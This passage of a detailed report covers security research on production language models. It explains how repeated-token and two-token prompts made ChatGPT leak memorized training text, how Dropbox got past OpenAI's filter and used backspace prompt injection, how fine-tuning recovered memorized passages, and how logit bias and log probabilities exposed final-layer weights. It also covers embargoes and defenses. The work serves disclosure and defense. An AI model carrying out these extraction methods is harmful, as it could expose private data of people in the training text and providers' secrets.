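Other evidence suggests that OpenAI had taken some action by 28 November. Nasr and colleagues thanked the company for working with them to mitigate the vulnerability and wrote that they believed it was now safe to share the finding. The refusal that 404 Media reported dates from the same week. OpenAI may have blocked requests to repeat a word forever before publication and filtered repeated tokens in API prompts afterwards. If so, both of Breitenbach and Wood's statements would be roughly right.

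Whichever account is correct, the API still accepted prompts full of one repeated token on day 57 of the 90-day embargo. OpenAI may have blocked other forms of the attack earlier. But if the October test is representative, attackers could have used at least one form for most of the embargo, and publication in September would have exposed people whose details were in the training text.

### Patching the exploit and fixing the vulnerability

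When the researchers published, they argued that blocking repeated words would only patch an exploit. They compared the problem with SQL injection, a common attack on websites that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a command where the site expects a name can trick the database into running it, for example to delete a table. A firewall that drops every request containing "drop table" stops this particular attack, but the website is still vulnerable because an attacker can do the same thing with other words.

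For ChatGPT, the equivalent of the firewall is a rule against repeated words. The researchers identified two underlying vulnerabilities, which are that the model memorizes training text and that it can diverge from its behavior as an assistant. Other exploits could use either one without resembling the original prompt.

The comparison understates the difficulty for a model's developer. SQL injection has a well-understood fix. The program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Divergence and memorization have no comparably complete fix.

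A reasonable objection to the researchers' argument is that memorized text harms nobody while it stays inside the model, so a developer that blocked every way of extracting it would have solved the problem in practice. The argument therefore depends on whether the text can be extracted in other ways.

In late 2023 and early 2024, Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's customization service to turn the chat models back into models that simply continue text, as they report in the 2025 version of the paper. The service lets customers train a model further on their own examples, and the stronger variant of the attack used passages that the repeated-word attack had already extracted. The table gives the share of output tokens that fell inside a 50-token match with the reference corpus, and the share of answers that contained at least one such match.

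| Model | Tokens memorized, as released | Tokens memorized, weaker variant | Tokens memorized, stronger variant | Answers with a match, stronger variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 Chat (70 billion weights) | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% | 3.71% |

Each figure comes from only 1,000 answers, but the differences for the two OpenAI models are far too large to be due to chance. The experiments cost $3 on GPT-3.5 and $30 on GPT-4. The repeated-word attack had failed on GPT-4, so a developer that tested only that attack could have concluded that GPT-4 was much safer than it was.

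The new attack could also target particular documents, which the repeated-word attack could not. The team held back some of the passages it had extracted earlier from ChatGPT and gave the customized GPT-3.5 the beginning of each. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75% of them, so most of the memorized text was still recoverable despite whatever OpenAI had blocked by then. For excerpts from published books, the model reproduced at least 50 tokens for 4% of the samples and at least 75 tokens for 2.5%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those books were in the training data, so the rate for the books that were included could be much higher.

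Any customer could use OpenAI's customization service for GPT-3.5, but not for GPT-4. OpenAI supported research into a weakness it had not solved by giving the team free credits and special access to customize GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues write that this attack looks hard to patch without significant changes to the service.

Divergence also persisted, as the tests on Gemini showed, and Dropbox soon found a gap in OpenAI's filter. Memorization seems a more important vulnerability than divergence, because a model that diverges without having memorized anything sensitive mostly outputs nonsense.

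### What it would take to remove memorized text

Removing duplicates from the training data is the obvious first step because it costs little compared with training. Its effect depends heavily on how finely the developer does it. Pythia's coarse deduplication barely helped the 6.9-billion-weight model, and it reduced the estimated total that an attacker could extract from the 1.4-billion-weight model by only 5%.

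Removing passages repeated across otherwise different documents too would mean indexing the whole corpus by passage and cutting text out of a great many documents. The tenfold reduction in the 2022 experiment that Xiong and colleagues cite suggests that better deduplication would help a lot. It wouldn't solve the problem completely, though, because Eichin and colleagues found in 2026 that some passages stayed memorized after appearing five times or fewer.

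Training for fewer passes over the data should also help, if the team was right that repeated passes made ChatGPT memorize so much. But it would raise the cost of running a model of the same quality. Nasr and colleagues give the example of a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights that outperformed a 13-billion-weight model after training on twice as much text. A developer that stopped training early would need something like the larger model to get the same quality, and would pay to run almost twice as many weights for every answer. For a service with 100 million weekly users, that could easily cost more than the extra training.

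Nasr and colleagues estimate that verbatim training text takes up roughly 10% of GPT-Neo 6B's capacity. They don't know whether the model would perform better if it hadn't memorized that text.

Differentially private training is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each change. Write M for the training procedure, D for a training set, and D′ for the same set with one example removed. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

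P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In other words, the result of training is almost as likely whether or not the example was there. This also covers anything the trained model outputs. Suppose that a model that had never seen a certain passage would output it with a probability of 10^-15. With ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10^-10, a model trained on the passage once would output it with a probability of at most about 10^-10, or one in ten billion.

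Google used those values for VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it released in September 2025. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with the openings of training passages, but it reported that the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That is a very large loss of performance for a company selling a chatbot, though a one-billion-weight model is poor evidence of how large the loss would be in a model of commercial size.

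The guarantee also weakens quickly when text repeats. VaultGemma's guarantee covers single stretches of 1,024 tokens. If a passage occurs in ten of them, the standard bound on its probability rises from one in ten billion to nearly one in a hundred. At thirteen copies the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability, though actual leakage may be much lower. Differential privacy would therefore protect an email that appears once in the data far better than a signature that appears on every page of a website. A developer would still need to remove duplicates first.

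All of these methods work only during training, so a developer with a model already in service has to train again. A model retrained on the same data in the same way would memorize much of it again. Retraining is also the slowest option, because the developer must repeat the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant and then test the result. Doing this within a 90-day embargo would be difficult for a large model. Retraining costs less if the developer is about to replace the model anyway, because it could add a preventive method, such as the Goldfish Loss used for Apertus, to a training run it was already paying for. Changing the existing weights would be faster, but in the experiments by Eichin and colleagues this required knowing which passages to remove. OpenAI could have started with the roughly 27,000 passages the team extracted, but the rest would have remained in the model.

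With output matching, the developer keeps an index of the training data and blocks any answer that reproduces a long enough stretch of it, without changing the model's weights. Unlike a rule against repeated words, this doesn't depend on how the attacker phrases the prompt, so it would also have caught the attack through the customization service if OpenAI had applied it to customized models. The main drawback is the size of the index. Holding all of the team's index in memory would take about 32 machines like the one they rented. For live use, a developer could choose a more compact index that allows occasional false alarms.

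An attacker could also evade exact matching by asking for the text in capital letters or with a symbol between words. A looser match would block more legitimate answers, such as the text of "The Raven" or a standard software license. An attacker could infer from any blocked answer that the text was probably in the training data.

Even so, output matching is probably the best option for a model already in production, since the developer can add it within an ordinary embargo. It would guard against the vulnerability without removing it, and more recent evidence on such safeguards is mixed. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which describes tests from August and September 2025, found that GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue after reproducing about 4% of a book. It still concluded that extraction remains a risk for production models despite safeguards in the model and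 in the system around it.

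## Dropbox's January 2024 report of a gap in OpenAI's filter

By 4 January 2024, OpenAI's API refused prompts that repeated one token many times. On 8 January, security engineers at Dropbox found that it still accepted prompts that repeated a two-token phrase, and that some of these prompts made GPT-3.5 output memorized text. A day later, they got the same result with GPT-4. OpenAI blocked such prompts within five days of receiving Dropbox's report. Dropbox published only a few examples, which is much less evidence than the 2023 paper provided, but enough to show that the filter had a gap.

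### A customer's security tests

Dropbox used OpenAI's models in its products, and its security staff worried about prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document overrides a company's instructions to the model. Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues (2023) described a typical test in *Don't you (forget NLP)*. They told GPT-3.5 to answer questions only from a short text they supplied, and otherwise to say it didn't know. Then they put encoded backspace characters in front of the question. With a few hundred of them, the model ignored the rule and answered from its general knowledge, and with nearly 4,000 it answered one question with the first 100 digits of pi.

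The team shared these results with OpenAI and published them on 19 July 2023, about six weeks before OpenAI received the draft of the 2023 paper. Dropbox reported that repetition destabilized OpenAI's models, but described the problem as prompt injection, not as a leak of training data.

In August, the team measured the effect by inserting a repeated sequence of characters between two questions and searching for the smallest number of copies that made the model ignore the first question. They published results for 926 sequences in Dropbox's public repository *llm-security* (2023). The strongest sequences needed 124 copies on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4, the strongest sequence was two tokens long and needed 1,728 copies. The test showed, three months before the 2023 paper came out, that repeating a sequence longer than one token could disrupt a model, though it measured only whether the model ignored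 a question.

### What the two-token phrases recovered

Dropbox found the first working phrase by chance during other tests. To look for more, its engineers wrote a script that joined random tokens into phrases and repeated each phrase in a prompt. The script drew from nearly all of the 100,256 tokens in the models' vocabulary. The table lists the three results that Dropbox judged to be memorized text.

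| Model | Copies of the phrase in the prompt | What the model wrote | Dropbox's evidence of memorization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2,048 | A description of jq, a program for processing data files | Four sentences closely matched jq's documentation |
| GPT-4, long-context version | 12,000 | Genesis 24, verses 16 to 27 | The text closely matched a 2016 edition of the English Standard Version |
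| GPT-3.5, long-context version | 8,000 | An account of the founding of Amazon | Many sentences appeared word for word in search results |

The jq result is the best documented. Breitenbach and Wood counted 11, 43, 21 and 37 matching tokens in the four sentences. They argued that GPT-3.5 was extremely unlikely to produce more than 100 sequential matching tokens by chance. The four counts add up to 112, but the matches were not sequential, because the model had left out or changed words between them. None of the matches reaches Nasr and colleagues' 50-token threshold, but 43 tokens is well above the longest chance overlap they had found, so the model had almost certainly memorized at least part of the documentation.

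The Genesis passage is longer, but Dropbox gave no token count for it, and its wording differs slightly from the published translation. The model may have blended several translations, since the Bible is among the most frequently copied texts on the web. Breitenbach and Wood couldn't get this version of verse 16 by asking GPT-4 to quote every version it could.

The answers also varied between runs, and the same phrase did not always produce the Bible passage. With 13,000 copies of the phrase, GPT-4 added verses from 2 Samuel and Esther, then repeated Genesis 24:16 until it ran out of space. The script's other published samples were less convincing. One phrase led GPT-3.5 to write a text about opening a bank account, which Dropbox thought was invented. Another led it to describe a region of southern France and then repeat one French sentence about a church. More copies of that phrase produced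 the text about Amazon.

Dropbox did not report how many phrases it tried or how many worked, so its results show that the filter had a gap but not how much text an attacker could have extracted through it. All three texts were public and widely copied, and none contained anyone's private details. An attacker would presumably have found private details eventually, given what the 2023 attack recovered from GPT-3.5, but Dropbox did not test this.

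The content of the phrase may also have influenced the output. One token in the first phrase was the name of the jq program, and a word in the second fit the Bible passage, which is about a young woman at a well. The 2023 team had seen a similar effect when the words "book" and "poem" produced literature. If a phrase can steer the model toward a subject, the attack is slightly less random than it appears, though it is still far from extracting a chosen document.

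### Why the 2023 paper had ruled out longer words

Dropbox's results seem to contradict Nasr and colleagues' finding that words of two or more tokens never caused divergence. Whether a word has one token or several depends on details that users don't see, such as whether a space comes before it. In the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, "accomplishment" is one token with a space in front of it and three tokens without.

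In the 2023 attack, most of the repetition was in the model's own output. Dropbox instead put thousands of copies in the prompt, so the model had processed a very long repetition before it wrote its first token. In the jq test, the prompt contained no instruction.

One of Dropbox's tests is consistent with the earlier finding. On 12 January, its engineers asked GPT-4 to repeat forever a two-token phrase that appeared only once in the prompt. The model was still repeating it correctly after more than 10,700 tokens, when the connection closed.

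A plausible explanation is that a model partway through its own repetition has an obvious next token, whereas a model that has just received a prompt full of repetition must start a new answer, whose first token is less obvious. The choice of phrases may also matter, since the 2023 team measured the effect with 40 words of each length, while Dropbox looked for phrases that worked. Dropbox also documented that some two-token phrases caused divergence when the model was asked to repeat them forever, so where the repetition appears is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

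The repeated-word attack failed on GPT-4, which is compatible with Dropbox's Genesis result because the two teams tested different attacks. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Nasr and colleagues defined divergence narrowly, as performing a repetitive task correctly and then departing from it. A model that receives a repeated phrase and immediately writes about jq doesn't fit that definition, since it was never asked to repeat anything. A developer relying on either the definition or the GPT-4 result could have overlooked Dropbox's attack.

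### How the filter inherited the limits of the published attack

According to Breitenbach and Wood, OpenAI's first filter reflected the 2023 paper's emphasis on single tokens. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not explained the filter's design, but it fits what Dropbox observed.

Suppose a filter compares each token in a prompt with the one before it and rejects the prompt if too many match. This filter can catch a prompt that repeats a single token, such as A A A A, but it misses A B A B because no token there equals the one before it. To catch A B A B, the filter must compare each token with the one two places back, and for longer repeated phrases it must look further back.

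Blocking individual phrases would not have worked, because a vocabulary of 100,256 tokens allows about 10 billion two-token phrases. A filter has to recognize repetition in general, but a broader rule blocks more legitimate prompts. Breitenbach and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that some users have good reason to send control characters, for example when asking a model to evaluate source code.

Dropbox warned in its repository that checking for specific repeated sequences might miss some attacks, and suggested that a statistical analysis of character counts might be more reliable. A prompt that repeats one short phrase has a very uneven distribution of characters, whatever the phrase is. Dropbox did not publish a test of this method.

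### From the report to publication

Dropbox reported its findings to OpenAI by email on 24 January 2024. This time OpenAI asked for the 90-day disclosure period, which would have ended on 23 April.

| Date in 2024 | Days since the report | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 9 January | | Dropbox obtains the jq and Genesis texts |
| 24 January | 0 | Dropbox reports its findings to OpenAI |
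| 29 January | 5 | Dropbox sees the API refuse a repeated two-token phrase |
| 19 March | 55 | Dropbox publishes, with OpenAI's permission |

OpenAI soon confirmed that the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 findings were training data extraction vulnerabilities, thereby accepting that a model can have a vulnerability even when the software around it works as intended.

OpenAI responded much faster than it had in 2023, but it had less to do, since it already had a filter and only needed to widen it. Breitenbach and Wood describe the change as a block on multi-token repeats, but they show only a refusal of the jq phrase, which they had already reported to OpenAI. A filter that blocked only the reported phrases would have produced the same refusal. Their post gives no results for new or longer phrases.

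Neither filter removed the text about jq or the Bible passage from the models. Dropbox also warned in its post that the attack worked on other companies' models and on popular open models, but the post mentions no private report to their developers. Companies that ran their own copies of open models learned of the problem from the post and had to build their own defenses. Dropbox planned to release its detector for repeated tokens to help them.

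The report included a second finding, which OpenAI did not confirm as a bug. An eight-token prompt asking GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever could keep the model running until the connection timed out after ten minutes. The model had by then produced about a third of the text it had room for, so Dropbox estimated that the whole answer would have taken about 30 minutes. An attacker could use such requests to run up a company's bill or slow its service for everyone else.

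OpenAI nevertheless added a time limit on its servers, which mattered more to customers than whether it called the problem a vulnerability. The error message recommended a lower cap on the length of the answer. OpenAI's reasons for not confirming the bug are unknown. It may have reasoned that the model was only doing what the prompt asked, and that the API already let customers set such a cap. The slow requests are closer to an ordinary software problem than the leaked text is, so it is a little surprising that OpenAI accepted only the leaked text as a vulnerability.

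### Why repetition makes a model diverge

Developers commonly join many unrelated documents into one training example, with a marker between them, so the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. The 2023 team suspected that a repeated token acts like this marker. If so, the repetition might make the model ignore its instructions and start writing a new web page.

Itay Yona and colleagues traced how this could happen inside open models in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). Their explanation depends on attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different tokens. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, and attention updates that list with a weighted average taken over the token itself and all earlier tokens:

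z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

Here each v is a list of numbers computed from one token, and each weight a measures how much attention that token receives. The weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. Models typically put the spare weight on the first token, which contributes little to the result. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and earlier work had found that sinks help models write fluently.

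To use the first token as a sink, a model must first recognize it. In LLaMA-2, the researchers found that this happens in two steps:

1. In the first layer, each token mostly attends to tokens other than itself. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which leaves a distinctive mark on its list of numbers.
2. In an early layer, one or two units, which the researchers call sink neurons, respond to this mark and add very large values to the list. Later layers then give the token a great deal of attention.

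The first step really detects whether a token has only itself to attend to, not its position. A token at the end of a long repetition is in nearly the same situation because it can attend only to copies of itself.

The mathematics makes this precise. Suppose a prompt has k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of one token, whose list of numbers is v. A token alone in a sequence would have z = v exactly. For the last copy, no single weight can exceed c/n, where c is a constant that depends on the model, so the k ordinary tokens together receive at most kc/n of the attention. The rest goes to identical copies of v. The distance between z and v is then at most

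2rkc/n

where r is the length of the longest v in the prompt. Doubling the number of copies halves this bound. Yona and colleagues also proved that the same convergence holds after all the later layers, so with enough copies the model can't distinguish the last one from a token standing alone at the start of a document. The sink neurons then respond to it as they would to a real first token.

Their experiments support this account. They identified one or two sink neurons in each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and measured how many copies of a token it took to create a false sink: 450 for LLaMA-1, 1,000 for LLaMA-2, 1,200 for Mistral and 4,000 for Llama 3. Setting the sink neurons to zero shrank the very large values for both the first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the same neurons cause both. But some words never created sinks in LLaMA-2, however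 often they were repeated. ChatGPT's response also varied greatly with the word, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

The proof covers repetitions of a single token. If a prompt alternates between two tokens, the average approaches a mixture of their two lists, which matches neither token. Another finding by the team suggests how a two-token phrase could still work. In LLaMA-2, different parts of the first layer mark different groups of tokens, and a sequence of distinct tokens from one group can create a sink without any repetition. Even two unrelated words from the same group produced unusually large values for both words.

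The researchers called this a cluster attack and noted that it would easily bypass a filter for repeated tokens. If OpenAI's models contain similar groups, they could explain why only some two-token phrases worked for Dropbox. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the test requires access to a model's internal values, and the researchers found that the details of the first layer were specific to LLaMA-2. They did not measure how often the cluster attack extracts training data.

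### A change inside the model

Yona and colleagues proposed a patch that prevents false sinks. When the model reads a prompt, the patch records the sink neuron's value for the second token, where it is normally low. It then sets the neuron to this value for every later token in the prompt and every token the model generates, so only the first token can become a sink.

The researchers tested whether the patch damaged the models by comparing their scores with and without it on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. LLaMA-2 changed by less than one percentage point on every test. LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on a test of truthfulness and barely changed on the others. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five. The researchers describe these changes as negligible, which seems fair for LLaMA-2, but Mistral's consistent losses suggest that the patch weakened it slightly.

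The evidence that the patch stops the attack is weaker. The paper shows example responses from before and after patching, but it doesn't report how often the patched models still diverge. The researchers acknowledge that the patch does not fully fix this type of model's weakness to repeated tokens.

The patch changes how one neuron behaves while the model runs, but all the memorized text remains in the weights. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's customization service to turn a model back into one that continues text. That attack doesn't depend on repetition, so an attacker could presumably still use it to extract memorized text from a patched model.

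The researchers also don't know why a false sink would lead a model to output memorized text rather than invented text. Their main example of a leak came from a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, which wrote a few sentences about 3D printing that paraphrased a web page in its training data. The 2023 paper counted only word-for-word copies as extraction, so this example would not qualify. The mechanism is a much better explanation of why models diverge than of why ChatGPT leaked so much more than the open models once it diverged.

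The patch still has an advantage over OpenAI's filters as a defense against divergence. It should stop any phrase that works through the sink neuron it controls, even an unpublished one, without having to recognize the prompt. People who run open models can also install it themselves, since the researchers published their code, but they would first have to find the sink neurons in their model.

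## Recovering part of a model's weights through its API (2024)

In March 2024, less than four months after publishing the repeated-word attack, several of the same researchers showed that customers could calculate some of a production model's weights from its API's answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, up to a transformation that no outsider can undo. They also found the exact width of that layer in three newer models.

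The final layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs anyway, without retraining their models.

Researchers call this kind of attack model stealing. The term also covers training an imitation on a model's answers, as researchers did with Proofpoint's email classifier. An imitation only behaves like the original, whereas Carlini and colleagues recovered numbers that correspond to the actual weights. Earlier attacks that recovered such numbers worked only on much smaller and simpler networks.

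### How scores reveal the final layer

Before a model picks its next token, it condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It then scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying this vector by the final matrix, a table of weights that has one row per token and stays the same for every prompt. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden vector and adds up the results.

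The hidden size, which is the length of the hidden vector, is much smaller than the vocabulary. The smallest LLaMA model has a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers. The scores therefore can't vary freely, and an outsider who collects enough of them can detect this constraint.

Here is an invented model with a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens:

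| Token | Row of the final matrix | Scores for prompt 1, hidden vector (2, 1) | Scores for prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 3) | Scores for prompt 3, hidden vector (3, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| E | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

For prompt 1, for example, the score of C is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

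Suppose an attacker sees only the scores. The attacker looks for two multipliers, a and b, such that a times the first column of scores plus b times the second gives the third. Tokens A and B supply two equations:

2a + b = 3
a + 3b = −1

The solution is a = 2 and b = −1. These multipliers predict scores of 2 × 4 − 7 = 1 for C, 7 for D and −4 for E, all of which are correct. If the five scores were unrelated, the predictions would almost certainly be wrong. The same method works for any further prompt, because every column of scores is a mixture of the first two. The attacker concludes that the hidden size is 2 without having seen a hidden vector.

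The first two columns also reveal most of the matrix. Their rows are (2, 1) for A, (1, 3) for B and (4, 7) for C. Together, the columns equal the true matrix multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table, so their rows differ from the true rows but keep the same relations to one another. For example, C's row equals A's row plus twice B's row in both. The true matrix holds ten numbers and the unknown table holds four, so the attacker has in effect learned six.

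More queries can't recover the missing four, because a different model could use the attacker's table as its final matrix, with its earlier layers adjusted to compensate, and produce exactly the same scores for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues proved that a similar ambiguity affects all the common designs of language model. They found a way to reduce it by about half, but the calculation takes too long for commercial-size models.

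Real scores also contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much a table of numbers varies in each independent direction, and counted the directions that stood clearly above the rounding noise. The count was within one of the true hidden size for five of the six open models they tested. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary precision the model barely uses the other 11 directions.

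### The two API features that exposed the scores

The team knew of no production API that returned all of a model's scores, but OpenAI and Google both offered two options that together revealed them.

With the log-probability option, the API returned the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens (five, in OpenAI's case). The difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their scores. The logit bias option let customers add a number to the scores of chosen tokens before the API calculated the probabilities. Customers used this, for example, to ban certain words or confine a model to a fixed set of answers.

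A large enough bias pushes any token into the top five, where its log probability becomes visible. The customer can then subtract the known bias. One of the five places must hold a reference token, so each query yields four new scores. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that a complete column for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 25,000 queries. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer queries, because scores for slightly more tokens than the hidden size are enough.

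### What the team recovered

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models, the only production models they had advance permission to attack. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 offered the same API features, but they reported no results for either.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
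| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for attacks that the team chose not to run because it wanted to protect the weights. The paper's wording is a little careless here. According to one passage, recovering the whole layer worked on all five models, but the results cover only ada and babbage. The abstract also puts the cost for gpt-3.5-turbo at under $2,000, which fits the instruct version but not the chat model.

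The results were unusually well verified for an attack on a secret model. OpenAI confirmed all five hidden sizes. For ada and babbage, the paper also compares the recovered matrices with the real ones. After fitting the unknown transformation, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the team's tests on open models, a randomly filled matrix had a typical error of about 0.02. The fitting can't explain the close match, because each column of the matrix gives one equation per token, far more than the number of values the fitting can adjust.

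Only a small share of the model leaks this way. In LLaMA's 7-billion-weight version, the final matrix has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because those include steps other than simple multiplication and addition. The hidden size may interest a competitor more than the matrix, since it tends to rise with the total number of weights, which OpenAI keeps secret.

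### Permission, embargo and a second discovery

According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular services that were not, in case a variant worked there. This was wider than the notification in 2023.

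They also got OpenAI's approval before extracting anything, which made sense for an attack that copies a company's weights. They worked with OpenAI to confirm the results and then deleted the data. The team later devised a test that shows which of two common designs a model uses just before its final layer. They could run it on the data from ada and babbage but not on the data from the GPT-3.5 models, because they had already deleted that data.

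OpenAI asked the team not to publish the hidden sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. The paper gives the sizes of the other three models because OpenAI had retired them and the team judged that disclosure would do no harm.

Withholding the numbers achieved less than OpenAI might have hoped, because Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California had independently found the same weakness. They queried gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024, during the other team's embargo, and published in March. From nearly 6,000 sets of scores, they measured a hidden size between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could only have inflated the measurement.

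That guess is shaky. The hidden dimension of 1,536 that Carlini and colleagues recovered from babbage-002 is not a power of two, and 4,608, a multiple of 512, lies inside the measured range. OpenAI has not confirmed either number. Still, an outside team got a rough figure for under $1,000 without OpenAI's help. The quick rediscovery is a reason for a short embargo, as were the August 2023 posts about repeated words.

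Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should not treat the weakness as a bug. The set of score columns a model can produce is specific to that model, so customers could use it to detect an unannounced change of model or to catch a company selling access to somebody else's open model in breach of its license. The researchers argued that these benefits outweigh the harm, since knowing the hidden size does not let a competitor improve its own model.

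The argument is stronger here than for memorized text, because a leak of the final layer mainly reveals some of the provider's secrets, while a leak of training text can harm people who never dealt with the provider. But a customer can't choose which uses of the exposed scores to allow, and a provider has little reason to accept outside audits that also reveal its trade secrets.

### What the providers changed and what customers lost

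Google changed its API after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the team's blog post, both companies limited queries that combine logit bias with log probabilities. OpenAI's API still applies the bias when picking a token, but the log probabilities it returns no longer reflect it. The paper does not describe Google's change in the same detail.

OpenAI's customers noticed the change before they knew the reason for it. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that code from a month earlier no longer had the same effect. The code used logit bias to raise chosen tokens so that only they would appear in the list of log probabilities. This is useful when a program sorts news headlines into fixed categories, because it shows the probability the model assigns to each category. After the change, the list shows the tokens that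 are most likely without the bias, so an unlikely category may be missing.

A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* reported that the API now returned up to 20 log probabilities instead of five. This makes up for part of the loss, since most plausible answers will be among the first 20, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the probability of one particular token. A user in a later thread, *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, asked for that and was told that OpenAI seemed to be preventing it to protect its models. Another user, in *Logit_bias not working as expected*, complained that developers could no longer see when the model was about to call a function (ask the developer's program to do something).

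Customers lost fairly little, because they can still ban words and steer answers. Removing logit bias entirely, the simplest defense the team listed, would have taken away much more.

The team also tried a defense that alters the model without retraining it. They added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's final matrix and fed them random noise, which made the model's hidden size appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. The columns added so little to the output that the model's predictions were essentially unaffected. Storing weights less precisely gave no protection, as the attack found LLaMA 7B's hidden size equally well at 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight.

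### Why an interface change worked better here than for memorization

This attack exploits a pattern that is more common than heavy memorization. Any model whose hidden vector is much shorter than its vocabulary has this pattern, shown in the five-token example, regardless of its training data. Removing it requires a different architecture and, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, training a new model.

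This flaw was nevertheless easier to deal with than training data extraction, in which memorized text appears in the model's answers. Recovering weights requires precise numbers from the API, and a provider can stop returning those while still selling the same answers. Anthropic's API had never offered logit bias, so the attack didn't work on it.

Whether the flaw belongs to the model is debatable. The pattern is in the weights, but customers could exploit it only because of two options in the surrounding software. A provider that had classified the report as purely a model problem might have waited for its next training run, even though a change to the API was enough to make the attack much more expensive.

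### Whether the remedy held

OpenAI's change meant the attack needed more queries, but did not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues had anticipated such a change and developed versions of the attack that need no log probabilities. An attacker raises the bias on a token until the model just starts to pick it. The bias at that point equals the gap between the token's score and the top score. Raising several tokens' biases at once saves queries. The best version took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query for the original method.

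The researchers estimated that the overall cost increased about tenfold. If that applies to the chat model, finding its hidden size would have cost about $8,000 instead of $800, and a competitor could easily afford the higher amount.

They also calculated the fewest queries such an attack could need. OpenAI's API accepted biases on at most 300 tokens per query, so an answer that names one of those tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 300). At the precision the team achieved, an attack would therefore need at least about three queries per score, close to the 3.7 they used. The calculation assumes that scores are spread evenly over a range, which real scores aren't, so the true minimum may be lower. Even so, it lets a provider roughly estimate how well its defense works, which OpenAI could not do for its filter for repeated tokens.

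Finlayson and colleagues pointed out a weakness in relying on cost to deter attackers. Once an attacker has collected enough complete columns from a model, each new column takes far fewer queries, because a few thousand of its scores determine the rest. One attacker could pay to collect the columns and publish them for everyone else.

The slower route was still available in 2025. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a paper on uncovering hidden prompts, describes OpenAI's API as offering logit bias, the option of always picking the top token, and the log probability of that token. These features are enough to find any token's log probability by repeated trials.

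The longer list of log probabilities also exposed the number format in which a model computes its scores, a minor secret compared with the weights. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out this format from 20 log probabilities returned by a single call. The log probabilities determine the scores except for one constant added to all of them, so the researchers searched for a constant that turned every log probability into a number that a given format can store. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

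*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers had removed or restricted logit bias and returned only the log probability of the token the model picked. These restrictions don't seem to be universal, since OpenAI's help page still explains how to use logit bias. Where they do apply, they block the 2024 method, including the versions that need no log probabilities.

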